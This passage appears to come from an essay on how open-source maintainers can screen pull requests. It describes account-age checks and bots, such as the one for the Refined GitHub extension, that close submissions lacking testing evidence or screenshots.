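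A human newcomer can pass those tests on their first day, but would have to wait to pass a check on account age. Some of the tests could be automated. A bot can close a pull request that has no evidence of testing and post a comment listing what is missing and inviting the author to try again. The bot for Refined GitHub, a browser extension, does this when a screenshot is missing. This takes the maintainer no extra time, though an agent can learn to supply a screenshot too.
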